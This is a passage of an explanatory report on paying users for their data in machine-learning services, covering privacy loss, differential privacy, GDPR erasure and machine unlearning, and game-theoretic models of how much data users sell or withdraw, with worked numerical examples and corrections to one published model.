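# Paying Users for Their Data: Privacy Loss, Model Accuracy and the Supply of Training Data

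## What it means to sell data to a machine-learning service

A machine-learning service improves its model with records of what people do, and it can pay them for those records. A mobile network operator, for example, uses a model to forecast traffic, detect faults and recommend tariffs. It trains the model on data about where its customers' phones travelled, when a connection passed from one mast to the next, and which apps they opened. Han, Feng and colleagues (2026) base the economic analysis in *The Price of Ignorance* on such an operator. Each customer can sell her records, withhold them, or let the operator train on them and withdraw them later. Withdrawals are costly for the operator because it has to rework the model. The model's forecasts also get worse, which leads to slower connections and more frequent outages for every customer.

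A customer who sells her data to a machine-learning service weighs the privacy she loses, the payment she receives and the quality of the network the service trains. Her payment depends on the data she sells, and her privacy loss mostly does too. The quality of the network depends on all customers' records, of which hers are a tiny share.

### The vocabulary of a data market

Suppose the operator offers to buy a customer's location records one day at a time. (The figures in this example are invented.) The customer, Mara, has a *privacy loss*, which is the harm or discomfort she attaches to the operator holding and using her data, measured in money. If she would be equally content to keep one day's records or sell them for 3 cents, her privacy loss for that day is 3 cents. The loss may come from dislike of surveillance or fear of a later consequence, such as more expensive insurance. *Privacy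 sensitivity*, written λ, is the weight a person gives to this loss. A journalist who meets confidential sources has a higher λ than a neighbour who drives to the same office every morning.

*Compensation* is what the operator gives in return for data, and it can be money, credit, a discount or a better service. The *unit price*, B, is the compensation for one unit of data. At 10 cents a day, Mara receives €2 for 20 days of records. Her *reservation price* is the lowest price at which she will sell a first unit. She sells nothing at 2 cents a day, but would sell one day at 3 cents. A related term, *willingness to accept*, is the smallest payment for which a person agrees to give up data, as measured in an experiment or survey. If Mara turns down €9 for a month of her location history but accepts €10, her willingness to accept for that month is €10.

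Mara decides how much data to sell at the *margin*, by considering the next unit. After selling 19 days, she asks whether 10 cents is enough for the twentieth, and her earlier sales matter only because they change the answer. In the model that Han and colleagues use, a user loses more privacy with each further record than with the one before, so a higher price increases the *data supply*, the amount of data that users sell or leave with the service. This assumption about people could be wrong. Once the operator knows where Mara sleeps, another week of nights at the same address may reveal very little more about her.

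Data usually brings the operator *diminishing returns*, meaning that each extra unit improves the model less than the last. The second thousand customers' records improve a traffic forecast more than the hundred-and-first thousand do. The *accuracy curve* shows how well the model performs for a given total amount of training data. Customers also care about accuracy, and a user's *accuracy sensitivity*, θ, measures how much they mind a fall in it. Someone who makes video calls from the train has a higher θ than someone who uses the phone mostly at home on wifi.

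Mara's sale also affects other people. Her commuting records improve the forecasts for everyone on her railway line, and they may reveal where her partner lives. An effect on other people that the price does not reflect is an *externality*, and it can be a benefit or a harm. When it is a benefit, people are tempted to *free-ride*, as Mara would if she kept her own records private and still used the forecasts that her neighbours' records make possible. Han and colleagues therefore treat the model's accuracy as a public good, like street lighting, and each user's decision to leave data with the operator as a voluntary contribution to it.

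Economists model this arrangement as a *game*, meaning that each participant's result depends on what the others choose. The operator first sets a price, and the customers then decide how much data to sell. An operator that expects few records at 5 cents may offer 10. The game is in *equilibrium* when no participant gains by changing only their own choice. Suppose that at 10 cents Mara sells 20 days of data and her neighbour sells 5. The three are in equilibrium if neither customer would do better by selling a different amount while the other's stays the same, and the operator would do no better with another price, given how the customers would respond to it. Participants can still be unhappy with an equilibrium, as when everyone waits for other people's data and the model is poor.

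Economists therefore also use a measure for the whole group, *social welfare*, which is the sum of the gains and losses of the service and all users. Suppose Mara's 20 days of records cost her €1.30 in privacy and are worth €3 to the operator and 50 cents to other customers. If the operator pays her €2, it gains €1, Mara gains 70 cents, the other customers gain 50 cents, and welfare rises by €2.20. Paying €2.50 for the same records would leave the total unchanged, because a payment only moves money between participants and affects welfare through the behaviour it brings about.

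### Measuring privacy loss with ε

In the operator's case, the natural measure of exposure is the number of records a customer hands over. Many economic models use another measure, *differential privacy*, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006. It applies when a trusted party, such as a hospital, already holds the data and an analyst wants to publish a statistic or a model computed from it. A person then sells permission to use her data in the computation.

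The definition compares two databases, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data. Ghosh and Roth (2010), in *Selling Privacy at Auction*, state it as follows. A randomised algorithm A is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S].

The bound still holds if the two databases are swapped, so one person's data can raise or lower the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. When ε = 0, nobody's data affects the outcome, so the algorithm can't produce a useful statistic. The factor e^ε is about 1.105 when ε = 0.1 and about 2.72 when ε = 1.

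The bound also covers whatever anyone later does with the output. Ghosh and Roth give the examples of getting unwanted phone calls at dinner and being refused health insurance. Suppose an insurer that reads the published result would have a 2 per cent chance of turning Mara down if the database held some other entry in place of hers. With her true entry in it, that chance is at most about 2.2 per cent when ε = 0.1, which is fairly strong protection. When ε = 1, it can be as high as about 5.4 per cent, almost triple the original risk.

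For small ε, e^ε is close to 1 + ε, so Ghosh and Roth argue that a person should value the use of her data at about the fraction ε of her expected future well-being. In *Approximately Optimal Auctions for Selling Privacy when Costs are Correlated with Data*, Fleischer and Lyu (2012) write the cost as the person's sensitivity, λ, multiplied by ε, and require the expected payment to cover it. A person with λ = €50 would need an expected payment of €5 at ε = 0.1 and €50 at ε = 1. The linear approximation is close at ε = 0.1 but rough at ε = 1, where 1 + ε is 2 and e^ε is about 2.72.

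This kind of protection reduces accuracy because an algorithm can satisfy the inequality only by adding randomness, typically noise on the answer. Cong, Luo and colleagues (2021) explain in their survey, *Data Pricing in Machine Learning Pipelines*, that data with less noise is more accurate but may leak more about its owners, and so calls for more compensation. The bounds also add up across people. If the records of a family of five change together, and each member has ε = 0.1, the guarantee for the family as a whole is weaker, at ε = 0.5.

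### Taking data back after training

A customer who has let a service use her data may change her mind. In the European Union, Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives her a *right to erasure*. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) lists six grounds for using this right in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). For example, she can use it if she withdraws the consent on which the company relied and the company has no other legal ground, or if the company no longer needs the data for the original purpose. The right has five exceptions, including freedom of expression, legal claims and certain kinds of research. It is one of the data-protection rights that people exercise most often.

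Ireland's Data Protection Commission says in *What will it cost?* that an organisation must handle requests free of charge unless they are manifestly unfounded or excessive, for instance because a person keeps repeating the same one. In that case, the organisation may charge a reasonable fee or refuse the request, but it must justify doing so.

Removing a record's influence from a trained model is much harder than deleting the record from a database. Methods for doing this are called *machine unlearning*. As Shrishak (2025) explains in *AI-Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision*, a report that the EDPB commissioned, training adjusts a model's internal numbers in many small steps, each of which builds on all the earlier ones, so the influence of one person's records is spread throughout the model. The most reliable remedy is to delete the model and train it again without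 those records, which is very expensive for a large model.

Developers can reduce the computing needed for deletion by preparing in advance. They split the training data into separate portions, called shards, and train a part of the model on each. When a request arrives, they retrain only the part that used the person's shard. They can even put the data that people seem most likely to withdraw into a single shard. Approximate methods instead leave most of the model unchanged and adjust the rest until the deleted data seems to have little influence. These save computing, but Shrishak warns that they lack strong guarantees, since two models with similar internal numbers can come from training data that does not overlap at all. Differential privacy does not remove the problem either, because it keeps each person's influence small but not zero, and Shrishak describes a policy of collecting requests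 until there are enough to justify retraining.

The French data-protection authority, CNIL, takes a similar position in *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024). It says people's rights extend to the trained model as well as the training data, unless the model counts as anonymous. It asks companies that still have the training data to consider retraining the model unless the burden would be disproportionate, and it lets them handle several requests in one periodic retraining. Companies may fall short of this in practice. When 32 authorities questioned 764 organisations of all kinds about erasure in 2025, the EDPB judged overall compliance to be average, and some organisations were weakly anonymising data instead of deleting it.

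The right lets a user reconsider supplying data even after training. CNIL notes that where a company relies on consent, a person can withdraw it at any time. A sale of data on that basis is therefore not final. Mara can request removal for free, but removing her data takes the operator computing time and makes the model less accurate, for other customers as well. Han and colleagues call taking data back "data redemption", and the operator may end up paying customers not to redeem data it already holds.

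How easily a user can change her mind about sharing her data depends on the company's legal basis for using it, and the EU is negotiating changes to those rules. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on GDPR reform on 21 October 2026. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German trade report, the text would expressly allow companies to develop and run AI systems with personal data without consent, on the ground of "legitimate interest". Many developers already rely on that ground, though lawyers dispute it. The position is not law, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own only in February 2027. Under the current rules, a person whose data a company uses on this ground has no consent to withdraw. She has to object, giving reasons from her particular situation, and CNIL explains that the company can respond with compelling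 reasons of its own.

### From privacy auctions to users who care about accuracy

Ghosh and Roth trace the idea of paying people for their data to a 1996 essay in which Kenneth Laudon proposed a national information market, where people would sell or lease their information for a share of the revenue. He expected people to join only if the payment was worth more to them than the annoyance of disclosure. Ghosh and Roth turned the idea into a formal theory in a paper that later authors date to 2011. In their model, an analyst wants to know how many people in a database have some sensitive characteristic, and buys permission to use their data through an auction in which each person states a cost. By November 2011, *Privacy Auctions for Recommender Systems* had extended the approach to services that recommend films or products, where some people's data matters more than others'.

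Fleischer and Lyu saw that asking people to name their costs can reveal private information. The owner of a damaged car loses more than other owners when a register of damaged vehicles becomes public, so a high asking price hints that the car has been in an accident. They instead had the buyer make an offer that each person accepts or rejects. They also observed that online services already compensate users implicitly by using their data to provide better services. Their formal model does not represent this benefit separately, however, and includes only a payment to each person and a privacy cost.

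Later work kept this division of roles. *Selling Data at an Auction under Privacy Constraints* (2020) reviews the auctions and offers of the preceding decade and finds that they all treat privacy loss as the only harm to the person who releases data. Accuracy is left to the buyer. This assumption fits a hospital patient who will never read the analyst's study, but it fits Mara poorly because she uses the network every day.

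Han and colleagues credit Cui and Cheung's 2024 research on unlearning with the first model of pricing for data redemption. In it, a service weighs the cost of unlearning, and users weigh privacy against payment. In Cui and Cheung's 2025 version, users also suffer when the machine-learning model becomes less accurate, and the loss depends on how much data all users withdraw together. Han and colleagues keep that description of the user but assume that the service doesn't know individual preferences, so it has to offer everyone the same price.

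Mara cares about accuracy, so she has a reason to supply records even when the payment is low, because they improve a service she uses. She also has a reason to hold back, because most of the improvement comes from other people's records and the privacy loss is hers alone. The question is how much data users will supply when they care about both privacy and accuracy, and whether a price can elicit the right amount.

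## How one user decides how much data to sell

Mara's choice is easiest to follow if we assume the other customers have already made theirs. The operator has announced a price, and its model already uses d units of her data. She chooses how many of those units, y, to sell, which here means leaving them with the operator, and withdraws the other d − y.

### Privacy, payment and accuracy

Han and colleagues write her payoff, the total that she tries to make as large as possible, as

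W = P(d − y) + B × y − θ × A(X).

Here P(d − y) is the value of the privacy Mara keeps by withdrawing data, B × y is the operator's payment, and θ × A(X) is the harm to her from a less accurate model. X is the amount of data that all customers, including Mara, withdraw. The other customers' choices affect her only through X.

A user's payment is proportional to the amount of data she sells, since every unit earns the same price. The standard formula for her privacy is P(x) = λ ln(x + 1), where x is the amount of data she withdraws and ln is the natural logarithm. Under this formula, the first records she withdraws add much more to her privacy than later ones do. It also means that each additional record she sells reduces her privacy by more than the one before.

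The logarithm comes from *The Price of Forgetting*, where Cui and Cheung argue that a user who has already withdrawn plenty of data gains little privacy by withdrawing more. For the formula itself, they cite two papers on wireless networks, one about transmission power and the other about access to a shared channel. The formula's shape is therefore an engineering convention, not something derived from how people feel about their data.

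Han and colleagues also allow a more general form, P(x) = λ(x + 1)^(1−k) / (1 − k), for values of k from 0 up to but not including 1. They call k the privacy elasticity. Its effect is easier to see in the marginal value of privacy, which is roughly what Mara gains by withdrawing one more record:

P′(x) = λ / (x + 1)^k.

Setting k = 1 in this expression gives the logarithmic case. At k = 0, every record is worth λ to her, however many she has already withdrawn. For k between 0 and 1, the value of a further record falls as she withdraws more, but less steeply than in the logarithmic case.

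The accuracy loss is A(X) = A₁e^(A₂X) − A₃, an exponential curve that Cui and Cheung fitted to experiments in which they removed data from trained models. Han and colleagues simulate ten users with 6,000 units of data each and set A₁ = 0.1, A₂ = 0.0000333 and A₃ = 0. A then rises from 0.10 when users withdraw nothing to 0.74 when they withdraw everything. The last unit withdrawn adds about seven times as much accuracy loss as the first, which is consistent with the usual diminishing returns to data.

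### When to stop selling

Suppose Mara has sold y units and is considering one more. She would receive B for it. The total withdrawn, X, would fall by one unit, so the model would become slightly more accurate, which is worth θ × A′(X) to her, where A′(X) is the damage that one more withdrawn unit does. Against this, she would lose P′(d − y) in privacy. She sells the unit if

B + θ × A′(X) > P′(d − y).

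As she sells more, the right-hand side rises because she has less private data left. The accuracy gain on the left falls, or stays almost the same. At some point the two sides meet, and there she stops:

P′(d − y) = B + θ × A′(X).

She sells data until her marginal privacy loss equals the price plus her benefit from the marginal gain in accuracy. Caring about accuracy therefore has the same effect as a higher price. A customer with a positive θ sells as much data as one who doesn't care about accuracy but receives B + θ × A′(X) per unit.

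With logarithmic privacy, P′(d − y) is λ / (d − y + 1), and rearranging gives her data supply:

y = d + 1 − λ / (B + θ × A′(X)).

If the formula gives a negative number, she sells nothing, and if it gives more than d, she sells everything. A customer who ignores accuracy (θ = 0) starts selling at the reservation price, λ / (d + 1). When θ is positive, her own sale also changes X, so y appears on both sides of the equation, which usually has to be solved numerically.

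A smaller k makes the customer respond more strongly to price. Doubling the price divides the data she keeps by 2^(1/k), so she keeps half as much when k = 1 and a quarter as much when k = 0.5. As k approaches 0, her response becomes a jump. A customer with k = 0 who ignores accuracy sells nothing below a price of λ and everything above it.

### An example with 6,000 records

Let Mara have d = 6,000 records and a privacy sensitivity of λ = 15, with k = 1 and no interest in accuracy. In an earlier version of the model that covers only privacy and payment, Han, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Quotation-Based Data Retention Mechanism for Data Privacy in LLM-Empowered Network Services*, drew λ evenly from 0.5 to 29.5, which makes 15 the average. Neither version names a currency, so prices here are in plain units of money. (The figures in this example and in those below are fresh calculations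 from the formulas, unless the text credits them to a paper.)

Her reservation price is 15 / 6,001, or about 0.0025. Above it, she sells 6,001 − 15/B records.

| Unit price, B | Records sold | Payment | Privacy loss | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 3,001 | 15.0 | 10.4 | 4.6 |
| 0.01 | 4,501 | 45.0 | 20.8 | 24.2 |
| 0.02 | 5,251 | 105.0 | 31.2 | 73.8 |

Each time the price doubles, she keeps half as many records, so the operator gains fewer extra records than the time before. Raising the price from 0.005 to 0.01 brings in 1,500 more records for an additional payment of 30, or 0.02 per extra record. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.02 brings in only 750 more for an additional 60, or 0.08 each. The extra records cost more than the posted price because the operator also pays the higher price for the records she would have sold for less.

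Mara needs a far higher price for her final few records. Selling the last one would add 15 × ln 2, or 10.4, to her privacy loss, as much as the first 3,001 records together. Han and colleagues give a much lower minimum price for all of a user's data, which works out here at 0.0217 per record. At that price Mara would be equally well off selling everything or nothing, so it is the right figure for an all-or-nothing offer. If she can choose the amount, however, she sells about 5,311 records at 0.0217 and keeps the rest, selling the last one only if the price per record reaches 10.4.

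Cui and Cheung's original model uses the same arithmetic, but users pay for each unit of data they withdraw instead of being paid for what they leave. A user stops withdrawing when λ / (x + 1) equals the price. At a price of 0.01, Mara withdraws 1,499 records in either case, so the predicted data supply is the same. But she pays 15 under the charge, when she would otherwise have received 45, which leaves her 60 worse off. A charge would also conflict with the European rule that ordinary erasure requests are free.

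The example's price scale deserves little weight. Cui and Cheung simulated 6,000 users with ten records each and drew λ between 0.5 and 30. *The Price of Ignorance* keeps that range and the total of 60,000 records but divides the records among ten users. A user with λ = 15 has a reservation price of 15 / 11, or 1.36, in the original simulation and 0.0025 in the later one. The price fell more than 500-fold because each user had 600 times as many records while λ stayed the same. Neither paper measured λ in real people.

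### What caring about accuracy adds

Now suppose Mara does care about accuracy. The operator pays 0.01, and once everyone has decided, customers have withdrawn a quarter of the data (15,000 of 60,000 units). Withdrawing one more unit would then raise the accuracy loss by A′(X) = 0.0000055.

Han and colleagues draw θ uniformly between 0 and 5. If Mara's θ is 2.5, the middle of that range, the accuracy motive adds 0.000014 to a price of 0.01, and she sells 4,503 records instead of 4,501. If her θ is 1,500, the weight the operator gives to accuracy in these simulations, the motive adds 0.0082 per record, and she sells 5,178, about 680 more than if she ignored accuracy.

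So whether the accuracy motive matters depends almost entirely on θ, which is an assumption. At θ = 2.5, Mara values the difference between a model trained on everybody's data and one trained on nobody's at only 1.6, while she values the privacy of her full set of records at about 130. The ten users' θs add up to 25 on average, a sixtieth of the operator's weight. Han and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy is a small part of the payoff at the scale they chose, and that it would matter more if θ were large relative to λ. A customer who relies on the network for her work or for emergency calls could well have a θ far above 5.

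If θ is large enough, a user supplies some data even at a price of zero. With 15,000 units withdrawn, a user with λ = 15 does so once θ exceeds about 456. At θ = 1,500, she leaves about 4,180 of her 6,000 records with the operator. The model can therefore describe people who share data without payment because they want a service to work well, which a model with only privacy and money cannot do.

Other customers' sales weaken this motive. When they leave more data with the operator, the total withdrawn falls, the model moves to a flatter part of its accuracy curve, and one more record from Mara improves the model less. The table shows how many records she adds because of accuracy, again at a price of 0.01.

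| Total withdrawn by all users | Extra records at θ = 2.5 | Extra records at θ = 1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 45,000 | 6 | 1,036 |
| 30,000 | 3 | 863 |
| 15,000 | 2 | 677 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 533 |

Even the most generous neighbours do not remove the motive completely, because the exponential curve still slopes when nobody withdraws anything. But for a user with θ = 1,500, they halve the motive between the top and bottom rows.

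### Errors in the published user model

The selling rule above differs from one that Han and colleagues print. Their general condition for the best amount to sell is correct: it sets the price plus the accuracy benefit equal to the marginal loss of privacy. When they insert the logarithm and the exponential curve in the next step, the accuracy term changes sign. The printed equation amounts to

λ / (d − y + 1) + θ × A′(X) = B,

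where the accuracy term should have a minus sign. As printed, caring about accuracy works like a cut in the price. A user with θ = 1,500 would sell nothing at all in the example above, when she should sell 5,178 records.

They add that the left-hand side always falls as the user sells more, and take this as confirmation that she has a single best choice. The claim about the left-hand side is also wrong, because λ / (d − y + 1) rises with y. In the corrected equation, the whole left-hand side rises with y, so it can equal a fixed price at no more than one value of y. The user therefore still has a single best choice.

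To prove that each user has a single best choice, Han and colleagues also mistakenly state that, for every k from 0 to 1, the marginal value of privacy falls as a user withdraws more data. At k = 0 it is constant. This matters only if such a user also has θ = 0 and the price exactly equals λ, in which case selling any amount of her data, from none to all, is equally good for her. If θ is positive, she has a single best choice because the accuracy curve bends.

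Their explanation of a test that varies k is also backwards. They report that a lower k greatly raises welfare, and say this is because the privacy function becomes more curved, which makes selling cheaper at the margin. A lower k makes the function straighter. With λ unchanged, it also makes selling more expensive, because dividing by (x + 1)^k reduces the marginal value of privacy less. Mara's reservation price is 0.0025 at k = 1 and 0.19 at k = 0.5. Welfare more likely rises because the formula puts a much larger value on the same private data. Her 6,000 records are worth 130 to her at k = 1 and about 2,300 at k = 0.5.

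These mistakes may not affect the simulations, because the code may use the correct condition. Han and colleagues say their simulations confirm that users with a high θ are natural contributors, but the average share of data supplied falls from 0.75 for users with a low θ to 0.74 for the middle group and 0.73 for those with a high θ. Under the corrected rule, the share should rise very slightly with θ. At a price of 0.01, raising θ from 0 to 5 increases Mara's share from 75.0 to 75.1 per cent. The printed sign error would produce an equally small fall. Neither version of the rule explains a drop of one or two percentage points, so it probably has another cause, such as differences in λ between the groups or the way the market handles sales.

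### Does privacy loss depend only on quantity?

The sign error is easy to fix. It is harder to defend the assumptions that Mara's privacy loss depends only on how many records she sells and that each additional record increases that loss by more than the one before.

Research on re-identification, which means working out whose records are in a supposedly anonymous dataset, suggests the opposite. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* examined phone location data from frequent callers in Shenzhen. The share of people an attacker could single out rose very fast as the attacker learned more points, each a place and a time. It reached nearly 75 per cent at four points, then levelled off at close to 80 per cent. Most of this kind of harm therefore comes from the first few records, and by the thousandth, each extra record adds almost none.

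The risk of being identified also depends on the type of data and the size of the population. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) notes that techniques based on location traces still work in large populations, while researchers have not shown the same for those based on app use or writing style. The paper illustrates its forecasting method with a technique that correctly identifies 99 per cent of people in a group of 100 and 80 per cent in a group of 1,000. The method predicts that this technique would identify only about 21 per cent in a group of 10,000. A hundred of Mara's location records and a hundred of her app records could therefore carry very different risks, and the same records would be riskier in a village than in a city.

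The prices people ask also don't fit the model. *Money Walks* (Staiano, Oliver and colleagues, 2014) followed 60 smartphone users in Italy for six weeks and invited them each day to sell items of information about the previous day. The lowest bidder sold the item and received the second-lowest bid, a rule that gives people a reason to state their true price. The median bid was €3 for one visited place and €1 for the fact that the person had taken a photo at a certain time. At the end, participants priced all six weeks of data in each category. The median for location was €22.50, only seven and a half times the price of a single item from one day. For the other categories, the multiple ranged from five to ten.

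In the logarithmic model, the average price a user needs per record rises with the number she sells, so six weeks of data should cost more than 40 times as much as one day's. The observed multiples were far lower, perhaps partly because the six-week data was anonymised or aggregated and the daily items were not. Prices also varied widely around the median. The mean price for six weeks of location data was €588, and a sixth of participants refused to sell it at any price. Still, the gap is so large that a steadily rising loss per record seems to describe these people poorly.

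If the first records sold cause the most privacy loss, the rule of selling until marginal loss equals the price no longer works. Suppose Mara's loss from selling y records is 15 × ln(y + 1). Her loss from selling all 6,000 is still about 130, but the first 77 now account for half of it. The point where marginal loss equals the price is now the worst amount to sell, because her loss on each additional record is above the price before that point and below it afterward. Her best choice is to sell everything if the price per record is above 0.0217 and nothing if it is below.

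At a price of 0.01, users with λ spread evenly from 0.5 to 30 would supply 75 per cent of their data under the original curve. Under the reversed curve, only the 22 per cent of users who care least about privacy would sell, but they would sell all their data. An operator that relied on the original curve would therefore get less than a third of the data it expected, and from an unusual group of people.

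### Choosing which records to sell

The one good reason to assume a rising loss is that Mara can choose which records to sell. If she starts with her daily commute and leaves a visit to a clinic until last, her loss from each sale will be larger than from the one before, even if a stranger could identify her from the first four. The participants in *Money Walks* made roughly this kind of distinction. They declined to sell location items more often than any other kind, and a quarter of the time they gave their highest location bid to avoid a sale.

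However, this defence conflicts with an assumption behind the accuracy curve. Cui and Cheung assume that each user withdraws a random sample of the records she supplied. The damage to the model depends only on the number of records withdrawn if this assumption holds. If people withdraw their most private records first, the lost data is no longer a random sample, and the curve for random deletion may not apply.

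Records also differ in how much they contribute to a model. *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (2025) assigns each data point a value and treats removing points with a positive value as likely to reduce accuracy. It argues that methods that handle all deleted data the same way can considerably harm the resulting model. A traffic model would lose a lot of accuracy if the trips people most want to hide were also the unusual ones it learns most from, but little if those trips were too irregular to help with any forecast. The direction of the error is therefore unclear without data on which records people withdraw. A service that sets a single price per record also pays as much for trips that don't improve the model as for trips that do.

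### What Mara would need to know

To follow the selling rule exactly, Mara needs to know A′(X), the effect of one more record on accuracy, which depends on the shape of the accuracy curve and how much everyone else withdraws. Han and colleagues list this requirement among the limits of their model, and note that even the operator may be unsure how accuracy depends on data. They also assume that each user's attitude to privacy stays constant, although people may become more cautious as they learn about the risks.

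How much Mara's ignorance matters again depends on θ. If she believed the accuracy effect to be twice its true size, she would sell an unnoticeable two records too many at θ = 2.5, but about 256 too many at θ = 1,500. The users who care most about accuracy are therefore the most likely to make a large mistake by misjudging the effect. An ordinary customer can see whether her calls drop, but she can't tell what her own 6,000 records contributed.

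She also cannot take the other customers' withdrawals as given, as she has so far, because their best choices depend on hers in the same way. In *Strategic Data Revocation in Federated Unlearning*, Ding, Wei and Berry (2023) find this mutual dependence among users who withdraw data from a jointly trained model.

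## Why users who want an accurate model still supply too little data

Ding and colleagues study users whose phones or computers have already trained a model together through *federated learning*, in which each device keeps its raw data and sends a central server only updates to the model. The users all decide at the same time how much of their data to withdraw. Nobody pays them, and they can keep using the model whatever they decide, so their only reward for leaving data in is that the model works better.

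### The withdrawal game

If a user leaves y of her d records in the model, Ding and colleagues write her payoff as follows, with some letters changed here to avoid clashes:

W = ln(S + g) − c × y − u × R × y.

The first term is the value of the model. S is the total number of records users leave, and the logarithm gives diminishing returns. The number g is small for a user who depends heavily on the shared model and large for one who could manage without it.

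The second term is her privacy loss. Each record she supplies adds the same amount, c, which is her privacy sensitivity λ multiplied by a measure of how unusual her data is. In the earlier model, Mara's loss varied from record to record.

The third term is the burden of unlearning. When some users withdraw data, the devices of those who stay have to train the model further until the withdrawn records no longer influence it. R is the amount of extra training that other people's withdrawals cause, and u is the burden of that training on a remaining user for each record she still has in the model.

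She leaves records until one more would improve the model by exactly as much as it costs her, which gives

y = 1 / (c + u × R) − (records left by others) − g.

If the result is negative, she withdraws everything, and if it is more than d, she withdraws nothing. In the earlier examples, records left by other users weakened Mara's accuracy motive. Here, when unlearning costs nothing, each record that somebody else leaves reduces her own supply by one.

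### A thousand users who each leave one record

Suppose all users are identical, depend entirely on the model (g = 0) and face no unlearning cost. In equilibrium they leave 1/c records in total, however many users there are, or all their records if they have fewer than that. With c = 0.001, 1,000 users leave one record each. If another 1,000 join, each user leaves half a record and the total stays at 1,000.

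The amount of data that would be best for the group follows from the payoff Ding and colleagues define, though they do not calculate it. (Figures without a citation are again this report's own calculations.) One more record raises each user's payoff by 1/S, so it raises the combined payoff of all I users by I/S. Social welfare is highest when this gain equals the privacy cost c, which happens when the total S is I/c. For the 1,000 users, that is 1,000,000 records, or 1,000 each. If each user has 6,000 records, as Mara does, the group should leave a sixth of its data in the model but actually leaves a six-thousandth.

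Every user would be better off if they all supplied more data. Each user's payoff is 6.91 in equilibrium and would be 12.82 at the best total, even after subtracting the privacy cost of the 1,000 records she would supply. She still supplies only one because she bears the full privacy cost of each record but receives only a thousandth of its benefit.

Donated data doesn't help until there is a lot of it. If an outside organisation gives the service 500 suitable records, users withdraw 500 of their own and the total stays at 1,000. The total is still limited if privacy loss rises with each record, as in Han and colleagues' model. A user supplies a first record only if her own gain from it, 1/S, covers its cost, so the total, S, cannot exceed 1 divided by that cost.

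Users who don't mind sharing at all would raise the total. If ten of the 1,000 users were like this, they would share all 60,000 of the records they have between them. The other 990 would then share nothing, and the group would have 6 per cent of the data it should have.

### Users with different privacy costs

When users differ, those who mind sharing their data least supply it. For users with equal amounts of data and no unlearning cost, Ding and colleagues rank them by 1/c − g and prove that there is a single equilibrium. Users at the top leave all their data in, users at the bottom withdraw all of theirs, and at most one user in between leaves only part.

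This example has five users with 100 records each and g = 0. The last column shows what happens if the service lets users withdraw either all of their records or none.

| Privacy cost per record, c | 1/c | Records left, any amount allowed | Records left, all or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.003 | 333 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.004 | 250 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.005 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.010 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
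| Total | | 250 | 300 |

The third user sees 200 records already in the model and adds 50, bringing the total to her limit of 250. That is more than either of the last two users would supply on their own, so they free-ride and add nothing. The group would do best with all 500 records, because even the last record is worth 0.01 to the five users together, which equals the privacy loss to the most privacy-sensitive user from sharing a record.

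The missing data probably also does more harm than the same amount missing at random. A user's c is high if she is sensitive about privacy or if her records are unusual, so people with unusual records tend to withdraw first. The accuracy term again depends only on how many records remain, so it does not reflect how badly the resulting model may serve people like them.

### Why partial withdrawal can reduce supply

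In the example, a right to withdraw only some records reduces the amount of data in the model, even though it lets people who would otherwise withdraw everything leave some records in. If the third user has to choose between all and nothing, she narrowly prefers to keep all 100 of her records in the model, and the total rises from 250 to 300. Her payoff falls by 0.02, while each of the others gains 0.18.

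A small change in her privacy cost reverses the result. At c = 0.0042 instead of 0.004, she would leave 38 records if she could choose the amount, but none if she had to leave all or nothing. The restriction would then cut the total from 238 to 200 and make all five users worse off. Ding and colleagues prove that partial withdrawal can raise supply, lower it or leave it unchanged, and compare the harmful case to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower. When they simulated ten users with unlearning costs, all three outcomes occurred. A regulator therefore can't assume that allowing partial withdrawal will protect a model's quality, although there may be other reasons to allow it.

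### When one withdrawal triggers others

Without unlearning costs, withdrawals partly correct themselves, because when one user leaves, the model gets worse and the next record from anyone else becomes more valuable. Unlearning costs counteract this, because a withdrawal makes more work for the users who stay and gives them a reason to leave too.

In one simulation by Ding and colleagues, seven of ten users initially withdrew all their data, users 8 and 10 withdrew part of theirs, and user 9 withdrew none. When the researchers made user 9's data fifty times as unusual as before, user 9 withdrew part of it, and users 8 and 10 then withdrew all of theirs.

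Ding and colleagues give a condition for when one user's withdrawal of data leads another to withdraw, but it does not follow from their own formula for a user's best choice. Suppose a user has a privacy cost of 0.003 per record. Unlearning would add 0.01 per record if the only other user withdrew all 200 of his records, and proportionally less if he withdrew fewer. When he leaves 100 records in, she leaves 25. If he withdraws ten more, their condition implies that she should withdraw some of hers, but under the formula she leaves about 28. His withdrawal leads her to withdraw only when the rise in her unlearning cost for each record he withdraws is large compared with the square of her total cost per record.

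Even under the correct condition, the supply of data can collapse. Suppose 1,000 identical users each have 90 records and a privacy cost of 0.00001 per record, and unlearning adds up to 0.0001 per record if everyone else withdraws everything. If all users leave all their data in, no one gains by withdrawing. But if each leaves in only about ten records, no one gains by being the only one to change either, because the cost of unlearning is so high. Payoffs are 11.4 in the first equilibrium and 9.2 in the second. Ding and colleagues' general formula for identical users gives only the first equilibrium, although they show elsewhere that the same game can have one equilibrium where everyone withdraws everything and another where no one withdraws anything.

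Mara's mobile operator retrains its model itself, so this kind of collapse is less of a threat to it. It would become a risk if retraining affected customers, for example through higher bills or a slower network.

### Paying for each record

A firm can close the gap by paying for data. At the best total of I/c, an extra record benefits all users together by c, and each of I identical users receives 1/I of that. A user's own benefit therefore covers only c/I of her privacy cost, and the payment has to cover the rest:

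B = c × (1 − 1/I).

With two users, the payment is half the privacy cost. With 1,000 users and c = 0.001, it is 0.000999, or 99.9 per cent of the cost. In a large crowd, the firm has to pay almost as much as if users didn't care about accuracy at all. This holds for any accuracy curve with diminishing returns, not just the logarithm, because one more record is worth exactly c to the group at the best total, and each user gets the same small share of that value.

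Lower payments have little effect. At a price B below c, users supply records until 1/S equals c − B. The table again assumes 1,000 users with 6,000 records each.

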